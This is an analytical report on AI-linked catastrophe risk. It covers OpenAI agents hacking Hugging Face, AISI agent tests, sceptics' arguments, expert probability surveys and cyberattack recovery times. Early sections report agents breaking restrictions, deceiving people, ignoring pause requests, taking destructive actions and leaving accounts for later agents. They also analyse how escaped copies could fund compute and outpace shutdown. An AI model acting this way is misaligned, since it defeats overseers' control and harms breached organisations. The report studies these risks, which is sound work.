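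AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it considers that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because alert people prevented it where there was no reliable technical barrier. One agent had also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. This is a very mild form of the persistence that worries Gruetzemacher, since stopping the first agent did not remove everything it had left for others.

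Neither incident meets the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the people running the tests regained control without much difficulty. Both might count under the literal wording of the European code. The incidents are also hard to classify as either adversarial or accidental. The agents violated restrictions and deceived people, but they did so to finish an exercise, and there is little sign that they were acting to stay outside human control.

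### Whether an escaped agent could last

Sceptics interpret the July events differently. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying of the agent, "It's not gone rogue." In Woodward's view, it did what its developers had asked, but cheated to do it. The agents also ran on their testers' computers, so they stopped when the testers ended the runs. Neither OpenAI nor AISI reported that a model had copied its own parameters and started running elsewhere.

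An escaped agent would have to pay for its own computing. Suppose one copy of a powerful model needs a server that rents for $25 an hour. Running it for a year would cost $219,000, and running a hundred copies would cost almost $22 million. The agents would have to earn or steal that money, and customers, banks and data-centre owners could notice. Staying hidden would also limit the harm they could do, because an attack on power stations, for example, would prompt a search for them.

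July's agents also coordinated poorly. OpenAI found that they got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. A large group of escaped agents would have to coordinate much better to stay hidden for years.

AISI took an hour after the alert to contain the agents, but they had already been active for about three days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week afterwards. OpenAI's agents had first gained unauthorised internet access during training on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this activity within days, but OpenAI did not begin a broad investigation until July 19, 54 days after the first access.

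Whether a population of copies would grow depends on how many successors each copy produces on average, a figure similar to the reproduction number of a disease. Suppose a copy runs for an average of 20 days before someone shuts it down. If it needs 25 days to obtain the money and computing power for another copy, each copy produces 0.8 successors and the population dies out. If it needs only 10 days, each produces two, and 10 copies become 320 after five generations. Defenders could bring the number back to 0.8 by shutting copies down after an average of 8 days. These figures are invented, and there are no public measurements of either time outside a laboratory. The disagreement is largely about whether the time needed to make a copy will fall faster than the time needed to shut one down.

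People who worry about escape expect the agents' time to fall faster. Within months, OpenAI's models went from always failing AISI's hardest hacking test to reliably passing it. An agent that can break into companies can also steal money and computing power, so the same skill helps it get out and stay out. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have abilities comparable to its July agents' soon. An agent running on an open-weight model could download another copy of its parameters instead of stealing them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers have warned that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

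The sceptics' best answer is that OpenAI had left out protections it already had. In a later test, the company found that using the normal ChatGPT setup could make its model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own results, obtained after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold improvement per agent would also barely reduce the total number of break-ins if companies ran a hundred times as many agents. Still, the July incident is weak evidence about what a capable model would do under full protection.

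The case for worry would be clearly stronger if an agent kept running for weeks on computers it had paid for or stolen, after its developer had tried to stop it, or if an agent reappeared after a careful clean-up. *The Singapore Consensus* recommends tracking abilities that would appear before a full escape, such as self-copying and resistance to shutdown, because waiting for the escape itself would be dangerous.

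The sceptics' case would be stronger if developers' detection times fell from days to minutes while agents became much more capable. It would be stronger still if evaluators gave strong agents a realistic chance to survive in a closed test network, with bills to pay and defenders searching for them, and the agents kept failing. The absence of known escapes is weaker evidence, since a successful escape might go unnoticed for some time.

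Better behaviour in tests would also support the sceptics' case, but test results are hard to interpret because an agent might behave differently when it believes the work is real. AISI could not establish exactly when its own agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional.

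## The view that these shocks are recoverable and the alarm overstated

Sceptics make three claims that people often treat as one: an AI-linked catastrophe is unlikely in the next few years, its harm would be limited because societies adapt and rebuild, and the warnings benefit the people who give them. Each can be true even if the others are false. An engineered pandemic might be very unlikely and still kill millions, and a company can profit from a warning that turns out to be correct. Someone can also expect frequent cyberattacks and think people could recover from nearly all of them.

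### The "day after" exercises

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios in October, Curi (2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within 6 to 12 months, and Curi wrote that many leading researchers and executives consider one inevitable. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs preparedness exercises but said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

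The planning is mainly about Congress. Executives thought no regulation could pass at the time, so they were hurrying to educate members and shape the laws Congress would turn to after a disaster. They assumed Democrats, who won both houses the following month, would move fast to shut AI down. They also thought a shutdown would be difficult for Congress, because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download capable open-weight models. Curi describes efforts to manage the political aftermath but mentions no plans for restoring water or payments.

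Sean Lawson, a communication scholar who studies how people talk about cyber threats, replied five days later in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026). He argues that the companies are repeating a script that American cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years. In this script, disaster is certain, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat.

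The name comes from *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched in 1983. In the early 1990s RAND, a research organisation that helped invent modern wargaming, turned the idea into a planning method. Participants deal with an imagined future crisis and its aftermath, then return to the present and decide what would have helped. A RAND study published in 1996 used an imagined Middle East crisis in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Other organisations ran many similar exercises, some in secret and some on live television. Lawson considers a few of them little more than advertising for security companies. RAND still uses the method in its Day After AGI exercises, where participants act as senior national security officials responding to a crisis over artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly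 matches human abilities.

The United States went to war with Iran in 2026, and Lawson writes that by October cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses. Iran's case is useful evidence because the fear of starting a war, which usually restrains governments, no longer applied. But Lawson only ranks cyberattacks against Iran's other responses, which doesn't show how much damage the cyberattacks did. One country's failure is also weak evidence about attackers with better AI.

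Lawson objects to companies using wargames to persuade Congress, and to the fear the games create, which often backfires. Lawson does not object to planning, and accepts that some researchers have made wargames more systematic. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) offers some support for the claim that fear backfires. It describes security chiefs at large companies who had bigger budgets for defending against AI but faced so many decisions that they had stalled.

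### How much the false alarms count against new warnings

Lawson is right that a "day after" exercise can't show that a catastrophe is likely, because its designers assume the catastrophe from the start. Whether thirty years of forecasts failed depends on what people predicted. Nothing like RAND's 1996 scenario has happened. But in 2017 NotPetya, malware that the US government attributed to the Russian military, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to a White House estimate. That is ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe, but only a twentieth of the lowest sum that would fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

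Forecasts of attackers' capabilities have held up better than forecasts of damage. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) points out that experts had warned for years that AI models would one day carry out sophisticated, multi-step attacks, and in July OpenAI's models did so.

A history of false alarms weakens new warnings, but it doesn't weaken other evidence, such as the results of hacking tests on AI models. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack in a given year is 5 percent. If experts issue warnings before 95 percent of the years with such an attack and 90 percent of the years without one, a new warning raises the chance only to about 5.3 percent. If AI models pass a certain hacking test before 90 percent of the years with an attack and only 10 percent of the years without one, a pass raises the chance from 5 percent to about 32 percent.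 These figures are invented, and nobody knows how well the hacking tests of 2026 predict real disasters.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, introduced the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they argue that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

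Part of their argument is that new technology changes the economy slowly. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a July talk by Narayanan, divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, early users try the products, and finally organisations rearrange their work, which takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work well. They took about 40 years to learn to reorganise the whole factory around the assembly line.

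Unreliability also slows the adoption of AI. Narayanan's team compared models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, while reliability had improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points. If an agent that is 70 percent accurate does the same 70 percent of its tasks correctly every time, an employer can give it only those tasks. If it instead fails unpredictably on any task 30 percent of the time, it is nearly useless for work that nobody checks.

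Kapoor and Narayanan do not conclude from this that no catastrophe will happen soon, though some people do. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption. An agent's unreliability doesn't protect victims much either. If an attacker's agent succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, 10 attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

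Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know that a catastrophe is improbable. They note in *At a glance* that they argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, an objection that applies to low estimates as well as high ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Programmers have long had automated tools that find flaws far faster than any person can, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Criminals could download these tools too, but defenders gained more because they had fuller access to their own systems. They admit that such transitions can be painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders eventually responded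 with better browsers, faster updates and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting who could own a computer.

They favour the same approach to AI. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the best models delays others by a few months, and extending that delay would require ever tighter control over research and publishing. For biological attacks, they would rather check orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

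The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who believes AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action because they can surprise even its developers. Thompson (2026) also objects to comparing AI with earlier inventions, because cars changed the world but did not improve themselves.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave the latest version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on November 10, when they announced STABL, a nonprofit research organisation. They still think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does. But they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and they say resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, "must become central".

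They also want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, so they plan to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, though, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Narayanan had already said in July that the normal-technology argument holds "unless and until" something of this kind breaks the pattern.

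They don't retract their original argument here, but they have changed its emphasis. In 2025 they argued that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policies. Now they write that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change". These claims can both be true because the changes they want are to hospitals, regulators and utilities, rather than restrictions on AI companies. Still, anyone who cites the 2025 essay as a reason to do little misrepresents their position.

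### Whether societies would limit the harm

Kapoor and Narayanan write that schools, hospitals and power grids will be "at real risk", but they believe that societies can limit the harm if governments invest in resilience. They find that the American government has done little so far.

Some defenders have adapted quickly. The security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios for *AI is about to supercharge cyberattacks* (2025) that automation had cut one manufacturer's response time to attacks from three weeks to 19 minutes. This example covers only one customer, chosen by a company that sells security products. But such speed would matter, because Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI's models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. Responding in 19 minutes instead of three weeks could let a company interrupt an attack lasting several hours rather than clean up after it.

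Lawson's doubts about panic also have support outside the AI debate. Sociologists who study disasters have generally found that survivors help one another and that mass panic is rare. A blackout is therefore less likely to lead to a general breakdown of order, although damaged generators would still need to be repaired.

The case for recovery is stronger for cyberattacks than for the other dangers. COVID-19 cut world output by about 3 percent in 2020, and output passed its earlier level in 2021. But the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, which no economic recovery could reverse. For loss of control, the case is partly circular, because societies can adapt only while people still have the power to change how they do things.

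### Who gains from the warnings

AI companies have an incentive to describe their products as dangerous. Business Insider's *OpenAI and Anthropic Keep Warning About a Future They’re Building* (2026) noted in June that both companies had published cautionary posts shortly before their planned stock market listings. An investor who reads that a model could disrupt the financial system also learns that the model is powerful. Lawson adds that companies can use disaster stories to push for policies that benefit them.

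If people stand to gain from a claim, that is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to think the claim false. Some of that evidence comes from people with less to gain. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) found that former officials and leading security experts agreed in February that a major AI-enabled attack was coming, although some of them may work for security companies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to warn about extinction. The resignation suggests that Coxon's warning was sincere, but it could still be wrong.

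Companies also have an interest in playing down danger. In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pushing for the quick release of the company's latest model, which had just hacked Hugging Face. Commercial interest would therefore lead a company to warn about AI in general while reassuring people about its own products. The sceptics also have something to sell, though much less. Lawson's newsletter has paid subscriptions, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were expanding their essay into a book.

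A speaker's self-interest matters most when they recommend a remedy. If AI companies draft the laws that Congress will take up after a disaster, they have a direct stake in what those laws require of them. Their advice is more credible where their critics agree with it. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes a plan to spend heavily on cyber defence for important organisations that can't afford their own, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to do.

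### Claims made about weaker models

Kapoor and Narayanan published their comparison with fuzzers in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the Astra models defeated AISI's hardest test network. A fuzzer only finds flaws, which a skilled person must then turn into a break-in, while the newer agents can do both. In *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues* (Krugman, 2026), the technology writer and investor Azeem Azhar said that models can now find many flaws quickly and chain them together, which he called "a new regime". Defenders may still gain more than attackers in the end, but the history of fuzzers is now weaker evidence that they will.

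The description of AI as a tool under human control is also out of date. Such control remains a reasonable goal, but OpenAI's agents were not under it in July. The sceptical case on biology is less out of date, because an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory, but the trial that best supports it mostly tested models from the first half of 2025.

The case for resilience has become stronger. If open-weight models stay only months behind the leading models, many attackers will soon have abilities that only a few companies have now, whatever those companies decide about their own releases. Delaying attackers is still useful if defenders use the time to prepare. If hospitals need 12 months to replace their most exposed equipment and restrictions delay attackers by four months, the hospitals can do a third of the work before the attacks begin. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions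 might help in the short run.

Lawson wrote after the summer's incidents, but the failed forecasts in *The Day After 2* were about human attackers, so they reveal little about what AI agents can do. The failures are better evidence against claims that a disaster is inevitable or will come by a certain date. A hacking test can show that a model can break into a network, but not whether or when anyone will use it to cause a catastrophe.

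## How likely each kind of catastrophe is

Published estimates of the chance of an AI-linked catastrophe within a year range from one in 10,000 to one in three. Much of the gap exists because some forecasters considered events that kill 50 people and others considered the death of a tenth of humanity. Forecasters also have few past cases to count. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the evidence on catastrophic risk comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement.

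### The Delphi survey's one in five

The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues provides the figure that best fits the near term. Its 272 experts answered questions in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, so 15 points on the top level meant a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

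The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 was 21.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 15.1 to 27.5. This assumes that organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. If they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the average falls to 12 percent. The researchers described these efforts only briefly, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

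Experts rated only the subjects they said they knew, and 84 of the 272 listed this one. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. The true risk could lie well outside it if the whole group is too worried or too relaxed.

The category is also broad, covering malicious software, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Two experts could therefore give the same answer even if they disagree about which disaster is more likely. If one gives a ruinous cyberattack a 20 percent chance and a mass-casualty weapon 1 percent, and the other gives the reverse, both would answer about 21 percent.

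The financial threshold probably accounts for much of the total, because $100 billion of damage is far easier to reach than a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. Some experts may also have added up many smaller attacks, since the survey asked about harm over five years. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, and five years at that rate would total nearly $105 billion.

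News coverage can make the figure sound deadlier than it is. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and gave the $100 billion alternative further down.

A separate survey suggests that the Delphi experts were unusually pessimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent.

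Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying that by the chance they gave of it ever happening yields roughly 16 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters. Almost any attack that killed a million people would also kill 50, so the Delphi event should be less likely than this one, yet the Delphi experts gave it 21 percent. Part of the difference may be that they could count intangible harm, such as the loss of democracy.

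### Estimates for a cyberattack

The highest published probability comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater. In *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, Attar and Habib (2026) wrote on November 13 that the firm was investing as if there were a one-in-three chance that a cyberattack would destabilise the economy within a year. They had compiled a history of cyber incidents from company filings, public disclosures and news reports, and found that both the total and the share attributed to AI had risen steeply. The average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had fallen from a month to 11 days.

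Those trends support a forecast of more attacks, but the one-in-three forecast also depends on how often an attack grows large enough to destabilise an economy. That forecast has no dollar threshold, so two readers could disagree a year later about whether it had come true.

The AI insiders Axios interviewed in October were even vaguer. Many expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. If "expected" means they thought it more likely than not, they were more worried than Bridgewater, but they may have had a smaller event in mind.

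FRI's panel gave more precise forecasts of ordinary cybercrime. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Even the higher sum would come from a great many separate frauds and thefts, and most victims would not need emergency help.

### Estimates for an epidemic

Forecasters have studied epidemics more carefully than any other AI-linked disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, and 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

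The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and put the risk there at 1.25 percent. They thought two fairly ordinary measures could remove most of the added danger. They estimated that the risk would fall to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

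Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the newest survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists no earlier than August 2025, when o3's result was already public. The median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was still 0.3 percent, lower than the 1.5 percent that o3's result might suggest.

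Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning that AI had not clearly helped novices in the laboratory trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged, which brought the median down to 0.2 percent. Respondents had disagreed widely in the first round, when the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

All these figures include laboratory accidents and attackers who never use AI. AI's contribution is the difference between the estimates with and without its help, which was 1.2 percentage points in the 2025 study. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calculates this difference for lone attackers only, using past cases and expert estimates. It assumes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a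 pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the increase of 0.85 percentage points).

In late 2025, a crowd of forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a higher figure, a 7 percent chance of a high-consequence biological event caused by bioengineering before 2030. But the question also counts animal and plant diseases, so a disaster that killed only livestock could qualify.

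### Military disasters and loss of control

None of these surveys gives a separate probability for a military disaster. FRI's panel named military systems as a likely cause of a major AI-driven event, behind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. It is hard to infer a probability from that, because one respondent may tolerate a risk of one in ten and another only one in a million.

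The likelihood of nuclear war is especially hard to estimate. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the yearly risk was constant over that period, the record rules out only a risk above about 3.6 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence. Nearly all of those years also came before modern AI.

The Delphi category closest to loss of control is AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. The Delphi experts gave it about a 17 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 9 percent with mitigations. Estimates are far lower for an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity, whether or not it involves loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's experts gave this a 0.3 percent chance by 2030, while the median estimate from four leading AI models was 0.47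 percent.

Some people who work on AI safety are much more worried. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Harford suggests that people often make such numbers up because the question is too complicated to think through. Others avoid numbers, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. "Meaningful risk" could describe a risk of 1 percent or 30 percent.

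| Who gave the estimate | When | Event | Threshold | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 experts, Saeri and colleagues | Sept–Nov 2025 | Harm from AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | Five years to 2030 | 21.0%; 12% with mitigations |
| 125 experts, Saeri and colleagues | Sept–Nov 2025 | Harm from AI pursuing its own goals | Same | Five years to 2030 | About 17%; 9% with mitigations |
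| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI-driven event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | To end of 2050 | 62%; superforecasters 70% |
| Bridgewater, Attar and Habib | Nov 2026 | Economically destabilising cyberattack | No figure given with the forecast | One year | About 33% |
| AI insiders, reported by Axios | Oct 2026 | Major event, probably a cyberattack | None | 6 to 12 months | "Expected" |
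| 46 experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Published 2025 | Human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| 77 forecasters, then 65, Parry and colleagues | August 2025 or later | Human-caused outbreak | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | 2028 | 0.3%, then 0.2% |
| Risk model, GovAI | Undated | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | None stated | One year | 0.15%; 1.0% with strong AI help |
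| Online crowd, RAND Forecasting Initiative | Late 2025 | Biological event caused by bioengineering | "High consequence" | Before 2030 | 7% |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI-related global catastrophe | 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.3% |
| Four AI models, Forecasting Research Institute | Sept 2026 | AI-caused global catastrophe | 10% of humanity | By end of 2030 | 0.47% |
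| Evan Hubinger, quoted by Harford | Sept 2026 | Human extinction | Everyone | A decade | Over 10% |

### Converting between one year and five

Comparing these figures requires a common period. If an event has the same chance p every year, and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one event in n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the yearly chance that matches a known total is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

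The Delphi figure of 21 percent over five years is about 4.6 percent a year. Bridgewater's figure of one in three a year would be about 87 percent over five years. For epidemics, 0.3 percent a year is 1.5 percent over five years, and 1.5 percent a year is about 7.3 percent over five years. RAND's 7 percent over roughly four years is about 1.8 percent a year.

However, nobody at Bridgewater has forecast 87 percent, and the rate is unlikely to stay constant while AI is improving. The four AI models' forecasts for a global catastrophe were 0.01 percent within 12 months and 0.47 percent by the end of 2030. Both can be right only if the average yearly risk after the first year is about 14 times the first year's risk.

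If the Delphi risk doubled every year, a five-year total of 21 percent would mean about 0.8 percent in the first year and 11.5 percent in the fifth. A government that planned for 4.6 percent every year would then overestimate the risk at first and be badly unprepared later.

The risk could also fall. Attackers may do the most damage soon after they get strong open-weight models, before defenders have repaired decades of old software. If Bridgewater's one-in-three annual risk halved each year, the risk over five years would be about 52 percent. Attar and Habib expect the risk to rise, because programmers are using AI to write new code faster than anyone can secure it.

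Even without a trend, uncertainty about the yearly risk lowers the five-year risk. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 60 percent or about 7 percent. The average is still one in three, but the chance of at least one attack in five years is 64 percent, because in the safer case all five years would probably pass without one.

### Which forecasters deserve more weight

Recent forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: advances they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

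Forecasters instead overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial. They predicted 27 percent, and 5.2 percent did. Virologists predicted 40 percent. Superforecasters, who had most underestimated AI's progress, came closest with 16 percent, though the groups were small and this was a single trial.

A model can improve exactly as its makers predicted without anyone using it to cause a disaster. Company leaders know their own products well, which helps them predict the next model, but they have much less insight into what criminals will do or whether a hospital has updated its software.

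Todd's finding still justifies a correction, and we can estimate its size from the FRI panel's forecasts. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progresses slowly and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly. If those were the only two possibilities, the panel's overall estimate of 0.3 percent would imply about a one-in-four chance of rapid progress. Someone who now puts that chance at three in four would get an overall estimate of about 0.8 percent. That is more than double the original figure but far below Hubinger's, which is equivalent to about 5 percent over five years if the risk is constant over time. The rest of the disagreement between Hubinger and the panel is about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

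The Delphi experts know the subject, but Saeri and colleagues did not choose them for their forecasting record. The researchers acknowledge that such experts tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its risks. Commercial interest probably explains little of the result, since only nine participants reported working for a frontier AI company.

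Bridgewater has a stronger incentive to be right, because it could lose money on a bad forecast. But an investor may sensibly prepare for a disaster it considers unlikely, so Bridgewater's working assumption of one in three may not be its best guess. Bridgewater could also profit if other investors became worried after it took its position.

AI models have a good but short forecasting record. One matched superforecasters on FRI's benchmark in July 2026. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers don't yet know how well this success carries over to less traditional questions, such as what would follow if some other event happened first. All four models in FRI's forecast come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they may share blind spots. In Murray and colleagues' cyber risk study, the language models standing in for experts estimated less total risk than the human experts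 did, and with less uncertainty.

FRI's epidemic estimates deserve the most weight, since they have a clear threshold and a fixed year, and the institute tested some of the same forecasters on a related question. The cyber estimates are weaker, but they would have to be far too high to change the ranking. If Bridgewater's figure were ten times too high, the true chance would still be about 3.3 percent a year, more than twice the highest single-year epidemic estimate. A destabilising cyberattack is therefore probably more likely than an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, though this comparison doesn't cover how much harm each would do.

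### Evidence that would narrow the range

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would be a slow way to find out which estimate is right. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of a destabilising cyberattack is one in three or one in 20. After a year without an attack, the chance that the higher figure is correct would fall from 50 to about 41 percent. After five years, it would be about 15 percent. For epidemics, five years without one would hardly help anyone choose between yearly chances of 0.3 and 1.5 percent, because an epidemic would be unlikely in that time at either rate. The chance that the higher figure is correct would fall only from 50 to about 48.5 percent.

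Forecasters can learn faster from events that happen more often. Parry and colleagues asked how forecasters would respond if a new laboratory trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median forecaster would raise their estimate of the yearly risk of an outbreak from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Most expected AI to help much less, with about 7 percent of novices succeeding with 2026 models and 11 percent with 2030 models. Repeating the trial would test their predictions about AI and show whether they revise their estimates as they said they would.

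FRI's experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to total $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. A much larger total would suggest that they had underestimated the harm as well as the technology.

Counts of AI incidents are harder to interpret. The number can rise because AI causes more harm, because more people use AI, or because investigators check more closely for its involvement. One incident can also produce dozens of news reports. A useful count would record each incident once, along with its severity and a measure of AI use at the time. The British institute came close to this standard when it reported that agents in its July tests took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 attempts.

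Near misses are more common than disasters, so they reveal changes in risk sooner. If investigators found that one in 200 serious intrusions at power companies led to a blackout, they could estimate the yearly risk of such blackouts from the number of intrusions. They would have to keep checking the ratio, because better AI could make each intrusion more dangerous. Companies would also have to report intrusions that did no damage, which many would prefer to keep quiet.

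Forecasts with clear deadlines would eventually show which forecasters have the best judgement, but only if people can agree on what happened. The strike on Minab killed far more than 50 people about three months before FRI asked its panel about an AI-driven event of that size. Whether a similar strike would count depends on how much of it investigators attribute to the software.

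## How long recovery takes

Past disasters are the best evidence on how long recovery takes. Most did not involve AI, but much of the repair work is the same whatever caused the damage. A company has to reload its servers whether a person or an AI agent broke in, and a utility waits just as long for a new transformer whether a person or an AI guided the drone that destroyed the old one.

A company may announce that it has recovered when some customers can order again, when it handles its usual volume, or when it has cleared its backlog and repaired its accounting systems. These points can be months apart.

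### Cyberattacks and software failures

| Event | Start | Partial service | Close to normal | Unfinished later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya at Maersk, a shipping company | June 27, 2017 | Ships kept sailing, with volume down 20 percent | After 10 days or five weeks, depending on the account | |
| NotPetya at Merck, a drug maker | June 27, 2017 | Packaging mostly running by July 28 | No clear date | Borrowed vaccine only partly replaced by the end of 2017 |
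| Colonial Pipeline | May 7, 2021 | May 12 | May 17 | Finance systems still down in June |
| Change Healthcare | February 21, 2024 | Electronic prescriptions by March 7 | Pharmacies by March 13, insurance claims by November | Some functions incomplete after almost nine months |
| CrowdStrike failure | July 19, 2024 | Within hours for many customers | 97 percent of computers by July 24 | About 99 percent by July 29 |
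| Jaguar Land Rover | August 31, 2025 | October 8 | Mid-November | |
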